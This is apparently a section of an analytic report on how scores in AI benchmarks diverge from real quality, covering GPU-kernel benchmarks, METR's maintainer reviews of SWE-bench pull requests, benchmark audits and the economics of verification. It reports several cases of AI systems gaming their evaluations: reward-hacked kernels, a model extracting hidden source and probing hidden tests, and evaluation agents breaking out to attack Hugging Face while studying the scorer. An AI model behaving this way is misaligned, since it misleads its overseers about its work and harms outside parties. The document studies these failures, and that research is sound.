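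A benchmark for GPU kernels typically runs each candidate on some test inputs, compares its outputs with those of a reference program, allowing for small numerical differences, and times both programs. A candidate can get a high score without being a better kernel if it handles only the tested inputs, reuses old results, gives up too much accuracy or interferes with the timer.

Checks in Nvidia's SOL-ExecBench benchmark flagged 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, for reward hacking. Some of these may not be cheating, and one agent may submit the same trick many times, so the share of submissions that contain a new exploit may be lower.

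Even so, a rate like this would be disastrous for a system that simply picks the fastest result. Suppose 14.5% of candidates cheat, independently of each other, and every cheat appears faster than every honest kernel. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one cheats is

1 − (1 − 0.145)^10 = 79%,

and best-of-10 would then return a cheat. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do even worse, because cheats would fill the entire top tenth. Even with q = 0.5, it would return a cheat 29% of the time, and many of its honest kernels would be mediocre. If better checks removed 90% of the cheats before the selection, best-of-10 would return one only about 14% of the time, and otherwise it would return the fastest honest kernel.

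These numbers describe a bad case, since real cheats don't always look fastest. But they show why softening the maximization is a poor remedy once exploits are common. A quantilizer needs a fairly harmless base policy, which a model that often cheats does not provide.

The choice of reference program can also exaggerate a result without any cheating. A new kernel that takes 3 milliseconds is four times as fast as a reference that takes 12. But if ordinary compiler settings would have cut the reference time to 4 milliseconds, the kernel is only a third faster than a sensible alternative. *KernelBench-Verified* used a fairer baseline and hidden tests, and both changed the speedups reported in earlier evaluations.

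A new baseline changes every speedup on a given task by the same factor, so the ranking of kernels stays the same. Hidden tests can change the ranking because they remove kernels that work only on the visible inputs. They become less reliable if developers keep using the results to choose their next version, since the search then begins to fit the hidden tests too.

Neither repair determines how much accuracy a user needs. TTT-Discover's record TriMul kernel, for example, complied with the rules even though its precision was worryingly low. A stricter tolerance could rule out such a kernel, while a milder search might return a slower one with the same problem.

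### Means that the score leaves out

A score can also leave out how an agent gets its result. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Better isolation addresses this risk more directly than a more accurate scorer, which would not have made the break-in harmless because the damage fell on a company outside the evaluation. The case for softening is stronger here than in theorem proving, because a quantilizer based on ordinary behaviour would rarely choose to attack a company. But its protection weakens when an agent makes thousands of separate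 choices, and nobody appears to have tested it in such a setting. Hidden tests can add to the danger by making information about the scorer more valuable, so evaluators who rely on them also need stronger isolation.

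## Field studies of software: passing the tests and being accepted

A benchmark for GPU kernels measures speed, which is most of what its users want, but most programmers do work that is harder to measure. They fix bugs and add features in large projects that other people also have to read, extend and repair. Passing the tests is rarely enough in a shared project, though people often call this work verifiable because a computer can run tests on the result. A programmer submits a proposed change to the code, called a pull request, and a maintainer, who is responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it. Maintainers make mistakes, but they check more of the intended objective than the tests do. METR has compared the two standards twice.

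### Eighteen tasks from two mature projects

The first comparison, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Human programmers had already completed these tasks, in 1.3 hours on average, and had written tests for their solutions. METR gave the tasks to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long overtaken, and ran the human-written tests, which the agent couldn't see, on its code. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the original human solution on GitHub.

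The agent passed all the tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests, each for a different task. They judged none of them ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Defect | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
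| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting or type labels | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 64% | 50% |

The pull requests that passed had far fewer functional errors but about as many of the other defects. This makes sense because the human-written tests ran the code but did not check its documentation or style. More sampling would not select for good documentation or style. Softer maximization of the test score would not produce them either, because the agent's ordinary output already lacked them.

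One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text while treating each emoji as a single character. The agent's function did exactly what the human's did, but it was longer, didn't use a helper function the project already had, and lacked adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix this. The average estimate for the four pull requests that passed was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on a task.

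The sample is tiny. Even if half of all passing pull requests were ready to merge, a sample of four would contain no mergeable ones 6% of the time. METR also reviewed the pull requests itself, and the two software projects have stricter standards than most.

### Maintainers judge what the tests accepted

In the second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three widely used Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that engineers had screened for fairness. Five models wrote the code, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR didn't tell the maintainers which ones were written by AI.

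Maintainers can also be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to adjust. For example, if the maintainers would merge a model's changes for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 50%.

Before the adjustment, the share of issues with a mergeable solution was on average 34.9 percentage points lower than the share with a solution that passed the tests. The adjustment narrowed the gap to 24.2 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the issues, and that maintainers would have merged their changes on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers rejected about 60% of the changes that had passed. The adjusted rejection rate is about 42%, which METR describes as roughly half.

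Press accounts can make the result look worse. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of the passing changes, depending on the model. This range does not include the adjustment, though the article also gives the adjusted gap of 24.2 points.

The adjusted figure is uncertain too. A sample of 47 human changes is compatible with a true acceptance rate from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted rejection rate between about a quarter and a half. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI changes as often as good human ones, and that they never accept bad changes. If they sometimes accept bad changes, the adjustment overstates the models' performance.

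Maintainers rejected some changes because they broke other code or didn't really solve the issue, problems that better tests might have caught. They rejected others for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Newer Anthropic models improved mainly on verbosity and following conventions, where GPT-5 was weaker.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a pull request after a review. All five models are also now outdated. But the study does show that a system that stops at the first passing change may stop at one that maintainers would reject. Drawing more attempts would not raise the share of passing changes that maintainers accept, as with other false positives.

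### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be too strict. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description never mentioned, so they rejected many working solutions.

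Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that only 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, whereas the 82 problems OpenAI counted make up 16%. One of Epoch's reasons is that maintainers had merged the original human solutions. This is good evidence that each problem has a correct solution, but not that its tests accept other correct solutions. In a small, non-random check of 27 issues, METR found just one where the tests had rejected a valid solution. METR was also counting actual rejections, while OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject valid code.

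OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after auditing the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and separately asked five engineers to review it. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

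The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score means about 587 solved tasks, but by OpenAI's two counts only 482 to 531 tasks are sound. Even if the top model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones, and perhaps more than 100. Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers named such weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. On other tasks, a model may have guessed a requirement that the instructions left out, or remembered the original solution from its training data.

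OpenAI conducted both audits and competes on these benchmarks. The first audit covered only problems that an OpenAI model often failed, so it was much more likely to find tests that were too strict than ones that were too lenient. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated either audit in full. Still, OpenAI had little to gain from retracting its own recommendation.

False negatives do little damage when a checker rejects correct answers at random, but Stroebl and colleagues left open whether a checker might reject every correct solution to some problem. The audits suggest that something close to this happens in real benchmarks. If the tests require a function name that isn't in the instructions, any number of correct programs can fail, and training on those tests would reward a model for guessing the name.

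### Three time horizons for one model

METR often summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. On the SWE-bench issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests, but only about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both values are rough because the issues don't vary much in how long they take, but METR considers the large gap between them robust.

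The definition of success mattered even more in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own set of software tasks. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it used early submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
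|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The treatment of cheating can change a horizon this much because it changes the success rate on long tasks. If a model makes ten attempts at such tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three, its success rate is 40% when cheating counts as failure, 57% when METR drops the cheating attempts, and 70% when they count as successes. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the 50% horizon by the first method and within it by the other two. Dropping cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval.

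METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. A quantilizer based on this model would therefore help as little here as with GPU kernels.

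### A company that doubled its output

Field studies can show what happens when programmers use AI in their daily work, which benchmarks can't. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. Staff had unlimited access to AI coding tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

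The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, and the projects still merged 85% of them. Only part of this growth came from AI. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers in the same months, and estimate that AI raised output about 1.5-fold. The company didn't assign the tools at random, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

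People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though a target based on a count rewards doing so. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. This share would probably have risen if much more faulty code had been merged.

The flat revert rate is reassuring, but it is a coarse measure. A revert requires someone to notice a fault and to undo the change instead of patching it, and it says little about whether the code will be hard to maintain in two years. The company also reviewed its code less carefully as output grew:

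| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

A merge at this company was therefore weaker evidence of quality in 2026 than in 2024. METR's maintainers examined every change they accepted, but by the end of this study the company was merging nearly a third of its pull requests without human review. He et al. read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as evidence that quality held up.

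The benefit also varied with the age of the code. Using AI raised output by 44% in repositories (collections of project code) created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. But the difference fits METR's results, which come from mature projects whose conventions a newcomer has to learn.

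*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also reports a decline in review across AI-related repositories at 224 organizations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Human reviewers looked at about 80% of ordinary pull requests, but the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest. Some of the rest probably involved AI too, since programmers don't always leave traces of it.

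### More code than finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations made 180% more commits (small recorded changes to the code). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions meant for users.

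Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which AI-written code and human effort complement each other. Their estimates imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work of reviewing and releasing it. For a simple illustration, give code and human effort equal weight in a single stage of production. Output is then proportional to

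(½ · code⁻³ + ½ · effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code with the same human effort raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

The same researchers looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown. A growing share of these apps had hardly any users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or whether people need more time to discover them. Their data also leave out software that companies build for internal use.

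None of this proves that weak tests slow software releases. A release also depends on people deciding what to build and when it is finished, and those decisions would take time even if every test were perfect. They are part of the intended objective, but passing the tests doesn't settle them. A developer who maximizes the number of passing changes therefore improves only one stage of the work.

### Which software tasks come close to exact

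A task's objective is most exact when an older program already defines the right behaviour. A programmer can run the old and new versions on as many inputs as needed and compare the results. A new feature has no such reference, so someone has to write down in advance what it should do and will usually forget something.

| Task | What a program can check | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Port to another programming language | Whether the new version passes the old version's tests | Readability, and behaviour that the tests miss |
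| Compiler pass, a step that rewrites a program into an equivalent one | Whether the rewritten programs behave as before, by testing or by proof | Whether the benefit justifies a more complicated compiler |
| Performance tuning | Whether outputs match, and how long the program takes | Which uses matter most, and how much accuracy or clarity to give up |
| Bug fix | Whether the reported failure is gone | Whether the fix handles related cases and suits the design |
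| New feature | Whether it works on examples written in advance | Whether it is useful, and how it should behave elsewhere |

The first three categories also differ in how easily a determined search can exploit their checks. A proof that a compiler pass preserves behaviour covers every input, while a port is usually checked with a finite test suite. In performance tuning, the timer can also be exploited, as the reward hacking in GPU-kernel benchmarks showed. None of the field studies measured how often maintainers accept AI-written changes in these three categories, so the classification is based on reasoning and individual cases.

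The best-documented case is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes porting it with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Dozens of copies of Claude worked in parallel, and the port took 11 days. He estimates that a small team would have needed a full year.

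Bun's test suite made this possible. It contains about a million checks written in TypeScript, which Bun itself runs, so the same tests could be used on both the Zig and the Rust versions. Sumner also kept the objective narrow by asking for a nearly mechanical translation with the same architecture, so Claude had few design decisions to make.

Even this suite was not exact. The Zig version had run the same tests for years and still suffered from crashes and memory leaks, which is why Sumner left Zig. So he didn't rely on tests alone. For each piece of code, at least two further copies of Claude saw only the change and had to look for faults in it. In one case they found code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

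Sumner reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 2026 and that, apart from a 10% faster start on Linux, hardly anyone noticed the change. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was newer than any public release. This supports the claim that Anthropic was using the port, but it doesn't show whether the port has hidden bugs. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, and people are more likely to publish an account of a success on this scale than of a failed attempt.

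The first Rust version of Bun still looks like translated Zig and contains code that bypasses some of Rust's safety checks. Sumner plans to make it safer and more natural to read only after Bun 1.4 ships. The tests can then confirm that each change preserves Bun's behaviour, but programmers will have to judge whether the code has become easier to maintain.

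## How much of the competitive frontier has exact checks

Bun's thorough test suite made its port to Rust possible, but most business documents have no comparable check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that such differences largely determine what AI learns to do. Under his "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily the results can be verified, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

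Wei lists five conditions that make training easier:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast checks: verifying a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Checks at scale: a developer can verify many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Graded reward: the check can rank solutions instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

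One of his examples comes from AlphaEvolve, which can search for the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A program can quickly check whether the 11 hexagons fit and can rank candidates by the size of the outer hexagon, so the problem meets all five conditions.

Most benchmarks lack the fifth property, a graded score, because they mark each answer right or wrong. Wei points out that a developer can still get a graded score by averaging over many problems. That works for training on a large set, but it doesn't help a search on a single open problem, where every attempt scores zero until one succeeds.

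### Testing the verifier's law

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But benchmarks are a selected sample because, as Wei says, those that fail any of the first four conditions struggle to become popular. A fair test would also measure how fast AI improves on tasks that are hard to verify.

Results in formal mathematics show that easy verification isn't enough. Lean checks a proof in combinatorics as reliably as one in number theory, yet AlphaProof did far worse on combinatorics, and h1 failed on nearly all the open problems it attempted. These failures don't contradict the law, because it covers only solvable tasks, but that limit also makes it hard to refute. Wei's prediction that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years has a deadline, but it is hard to refute for the same reason.

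Training also requires tasks of the right difficulty. Pareto's *90% of human expertise is not verifiable* reports that AI developers often want tasks that a model solves in one to seven out of ten runs. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, there is only about a 1% chance that any of ten runs will succeed, and if they all fail, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from the problem.

Of the five conditions, speed, scale and grading make a score easier to raise, while low noise determines whether raising it improves the real result. The predicted user votes in GPT-4o's training were fast, plentiful and graded, but they were a noisy measure of what people wanted. The law is therefore more convincing as a claim about which scores AI will maximize than as a claim about which human goals it will meet.

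### Expensive checks and missing ones

People call a task hard to verify for two different reasons. Sometimes a check exists but takes a lot of time or resources. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a new diet in seconds, but testing its benefits for the general population would take years. In other cases no check exists because nobody has settled what counts as success, as with a company strategy whose authors disagree about its purpose. *Benchmarking real work* makes a similar distinction and argues that existing evaluations contain too few tasks of either kind, and that this is a strong reason to be cautious about trends in time horizons.

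When checking each attempt is expensive, it is often possible to pay once for an answer key or a thorough set of tests and use it on any number of attempts. Pareto, a vendor in this market, says an expert might spend 30 to 40 hours developing one training task, and the whole process can take four weeks. At $100 an hour, 35 hours of work would cost $3,500. If judging each attempt by hand would take half an hour and cost $50, the automatic check would pay for itself after 70 attempts. It would be worth buying for a training run with thousands of attempts, but not for a report that a company needs once.

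These are the vendor's own figures, and they don't show AI developers' total spending on training tasks. But they suggest that developers will add checks first where many customers have similar problems.

When a domain has no exact check, nobody can build one until people decide what they want. A company could pay experts to write a scoring guide for strategies, and two graders might agree on every score, but the guide might still leave out what makes a strategy succeed. More optimization would then produce documents that score well without necessarily describing better strategies.

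Whether a task looks checkable can also depend on the model. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* compares attempts by 12 models, released over three years, to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing to check. The task became easier to evaluate as the models improved.

### Seven fields of competition

The table below applies Wei's conditions to seven fields in which AI developers compete. Wei did not rate these fields, so the entries are judgements based partly on the audits and field studies of proofs and software.

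| Field | Agreed goal | Fast checks | Checks at scale | Low noise | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Yes, if the statement is right | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Performance engineering | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly; timers and baselines can mislead | Yes |
| General software | Partly | Tests yes, human review no | Tests yes, human review no | Partly; tests miss design and maintenance | Partly |
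| Cybersecurity | Attack yes, defence partly | Attack yes, defence no | Yes, on isolated test systems | Attack yes, defence no | Partly |
| Scientific discovery | Partly | Simulations yes, experiments no | Simulations yes, experiments no | Varies | Often |
| Office work | Partly | Rarely | Rarely | No | Only through ratings |
| Consumer chat | No | Yes, with a learned judge | Yes | No | Yes |

A successful attack is easier to verify than a successful defence. A program can check whether an attacker has read a secret file on a test system. But a failed attack doesn't prove that the system is secure, because it may still have a weakness that nobody has found.

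Science also combines very different kinds of work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions, while Anthropic estimates that it takes up 27.6% of researchers' time. The scientists Anthropic surveyed rated finding ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analyzing it. A computer can confirm that an analysis runs and gives the same numbers twice, but not that it answers a useful question.

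### Where the usage and the revenue are

Anthropic publishes detailed, self-reported figures on how people use Claude. In February 2026, coding was the largest use of the Claude.ai website, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) adds that coding was moving from the website to automated workflows that call Claude directly from other software. Meanwhile, the ten most common tasks on the website fell from 24% to 19% of its traffic in three months.

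Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations by what Claude produced. It covers ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, but not Claude Code. Code and technical work made up about a sixth of these conversations, written documents about a third, and explanations, advice and similar replies another third. A request to explain an error message is a coding task that produces an explanation, and much of the coding now happens in Claude Code, so these figures don't show that coding halved after February.

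Counts of conversations also understate how much revenue comes from code. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and expects usage-based charges to remain the substantial majority of its revenue. Heavier use therefore brings in more revenue. In the June data, a conversation that builds an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. If a sixth of conversations produced code and each used five times as many tokens as the others, code would account for half of all tokens.

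The clearest revenue figure is for a single product, Claude Code. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst who calls it the biggest driver of growth and says that its annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion in February 2026. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's total that month at $14 billion, so Claude Code's share was about 18%. Coding's total share must be larger, because other companies also build programming tools on Anthropic's models.

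Anthropic probably depends on coding more than its competitors do. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a November 2025 survey of 495 US business decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The survey gave Anthropic 40% of business spending on language models but 54% of the spending on coding. If both figures are right, coding's share of Anthropic's business revenue is

0.54 / 0.40 = 1.35

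times its share of the whole market. If coding brings in half of Anthropic's business revenue, for example, it makes up about 37% of the market. Consumer subscriptions would lower the share further for a company with more consumer customers.

Wei says virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions. A developer that wants to lead on benchmarks therefore has a much stronger reason to maximize checkable scores than one that only wants to please its current customers.

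### The cost of doing work and the cost of checking it

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a model of why cheap AI output may not become valuable output. They give each task two costs. The cost to automate it is

H / (K · (A + P)),

where H measures the task's complexity, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is a company's private knowledge. More computing power or knowledge lowers this cost. The cost to verify the result is

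w · t / S,

where w is the checker's wage, t is the time until the outcome becomes clear, and S is the checker's experience. For a compiler error, t is a few milliseconds. For an investment in a new company, it is years.

Experts check faster than beginners but charge more per hour, so their checks cost more if wages rise faster than speed. Suppose a beginner with S = 1 earns $50 an hour and checks a report in two hours, for $100. An expert with S = 3 needs 40 minutes, but at $200 an hour the check costs $133.

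A company automates a task when doing so costs less than the human wage, and it can verify the result when checking costs less than the task's checking budget. This gives four cases:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

In the model, agents' work adds to useful output only if it falls in the Safe Industrial Zone. If agents supply 100 units of labour and that zone covers 30% of tasks, only 30 units do. Companies may still deploy the other 70 unchecked because checking them costs too much. Catalini and colleagues treat this unverified work as a waste of resources and a source of hidden risk.

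Data from Anthropic's staff support the idea that checking limits output. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The data are self-reported and come from a company that uses AI unusually heavily.

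Several of the model's assumptions are questionable. Unverified work can be useful, though the model treats it as worthless. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of reverted changes did not rise as human review declined. The model also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between human and machine work, so increasing machine output can raise production without limit. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between AI-written code and human effort. If that applies more widely, extra machine output quickly becomes much less useful than the model predicts.

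The model's "measurability gap" can mislead too. Catalini and colleagues define it as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can affordably verify. If agents can cheaply do half of all tasks and people can affordably verify only the other half, the gap is zero, but people can't affordably verify any of the tasks agents do. The overlap between the two groups matters more than the difference in their size. Catalini and colleagues use this overlap elsewhere to calculate the share of agents' labour that counts.

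Affordable verification is also a much weaker standard than an exact check. Catalini and colleagues observe that early AI products spread where people could judge the output in seconds, as with chat, images and short code. GPT-4o's users could also judge its replies in seconds, yet their approval was a poor target for training. A market can therefore grow quickly in a field where maximizing the score would be dangerous.

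### An estimate of the exact share

The following table estimates the share of revenue that comes from work with near-exact checks, for a developer about as dependent on coding as Anthropic may be. The estimate is an original calculation, not a published result. A check counts as near-exact if a program can verify almost everything the customer wants, and its errors are rare enough that searching harder still improves the real result.

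The published figures only loosely constrain the revenue shares, and nobody has measured most of the near-exact shares, so all of these inputs are assumptions. The range for general software assumes that ports and other tasks with a reference program are a minority of the work, since maintainers reject many ordinary changes that pass the tests.

| Field | Share of revenue | Near-exact share of that work (range) | Contribution to the total |
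|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | 1% | 90% (80–95%) | 0.90% |
| Performance engineering | 4% | 60% (30–80%) | 2.40% |
| General software | 45% | 15% (5–35%) | 6.75% |
| Cybersecurity | 4% | 30% (10–50%) | 1.20% |
| Scientific discovery | 6% | 10% (3–20%) | 0.60% |
| Office work | 25% | 3% (0–8%) | 0.75% |
| Consumer chat | 15% | 1% (0–3%) | 0.15% |
| Total | 100% | | 12.75% |

The central estimate is about 13%. The total falls to about 5% if every near-exact share is at the low end of its range, and rises to about 26% if every share is at the high end. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but defining "near-exact" too strictly or too loosely would move all the shares in the same direction.

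Changing one input at a time shows which matters most:

| Input | Range | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Near-exact share of general software | 5% to 35% | 8% to 22% |
| General software's share of revenue, exchanged with office work and chat | 25% to 65% | 10% to 15% |
| Performance engineering's share of revenue, exchanged with general software | 1% to 10% | 11% to 15% |
| Near-exact share of office work | 0% to 8% | 12% to 14% |
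| Near-exact share of performance engineering | 30% to 80% | 12% to 14% |

The result depends most on how much ordinary software work has good enough checks, and much less on coding's exact share of revenue. Someone who counts any test suite as an exact check might use 80% for general software, which would raise the total to 42%. That total is a reasonable estimate of how much work a computer can partly check, but not of how much work benefits from unlimited search.

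The estimate describes only the 2026 market. Better tests could raise the near-exact share over time, but the share could also fall, because developers may automate routine work first and then compete over longer projects with less clearly defined goals. *Benchmarking real work* argues that long software projects contain more tasks that are hard to evaluate.

### Softening everywhere or only where checks are weak

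Suppose a developer softens optimization everywhere as a precaution and loses half of its revenue from tasks with near-exact checks, but no other revenue. Under the central estimate, it loses about 6% of its total revenue. It can avoid that loss by maximizing hard where checks are near-exact and softening only elsewhere. On this simple view, caution about weak scores costs a developer little.

Softening optimization on some tasks but not others is often technically possible. A program can sample proofs from a model until Lean accepts one, without changing how that model answers chat questions. TTT-Discover trains a model on a single problem, and a developer can keep the solution and discard the trained copy. In ordinary training, a developer can use a light KL penalty for problems with an answer key and a heavier one for replies that a learned judge scores.

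Customers may not divide their spending this way, however. A company that uses one model for all its work might switch to another because of coding results and move its office work too. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing even one could matter a great deal. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic told investors its success largely depends on its ability to keep developing the most capable models.

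*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, partly because its models were weaker in practice. Its revenue still grew by 47% over the previous quarter, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, so a temporary lag didn't ruin the company, at least in a fast-growing market. But one quarter is little evidence of how a permanent handicap would affect it, and other factors, such as the season, may also have slowed growth.

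Softening could also reduce revenue where checks are weak, even if it improves the real results. Buyers often see a benchmark score or an impressive demonstration long before they discover hidden faults, so a developer that maximizes these scores can win customers from one that produces more reliable work. Catalini and colleagues make a related argument that companies have private reasons to deploy unverified agents, because others bear part of the risk. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini says competitive pressure makes it unlikely that companies will limit AI to assisting people.

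But people do sometimes notice bad optimization quickly, as they did with GPT-4o. Customers who use a product every day have more chances to find such faults than people who only compare benchmark scores, so the competitive disadvantage of restraint probably depends on how soon the faults become visible.

A developer also has to decide which domains count as exact, and it has a commercial reason to include more of them. METR's comparison with maintainers showed that counting every software task with a test suite would be a mistake. Softening isn't a reliable safeguard in domains without exact checks, since ordinary KL penalties did not stop reward hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The case for selective softening therefore supports maximizing hard where checks are good more strongly than it supports relying on softening to make weak scores safe.

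### Whether skills carry over

If training on checkable tasks also makes a model better at other work, near-exact domains matter more than their share of revenue suggests. Let E be that share, and let T be the strength of the transfer. If restraint reduces near-exact revenue by a fraction d, and reduces other revenue by T times as much, the total loss is

d · (E + T · (1 − E)).

When E = 0.13, a T of only 0.15 doubles the loss, so the strength of transfer could matter as much as the most uncertain input in the revenue estimate.

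Several findings suggest some transfer. When Shah and colleagues trained models on mathematics, lighter KL penalties led to higher scores on science questions as well. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports steady partial progress on its hard-to-verify research task. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and used freelance job postings to estimate that the value of a typical task rose by about 25%. The increase occurred in almost every kind of work.

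Each of these findings has a weakness. The science questions had answer keys, so they show transfer only between two checkable subjects. The research task was a single example, and the 12 models differed in size, data and many kinds of training. The value of Claude Code tasks could have risen because users became more ambitious, and the estimate is self-reported.

Other evidence shows that progress on checkable work doesn't fully extend to qualities that tests don't check. In METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a much shorter time horizon based on maintainers' judgments than on test results. Newer Anthropic models were less verbose and followed project conventions better, but Anthropic may have trained for these qualities directly, so the improvement doesn't necessarily come from better test performance.

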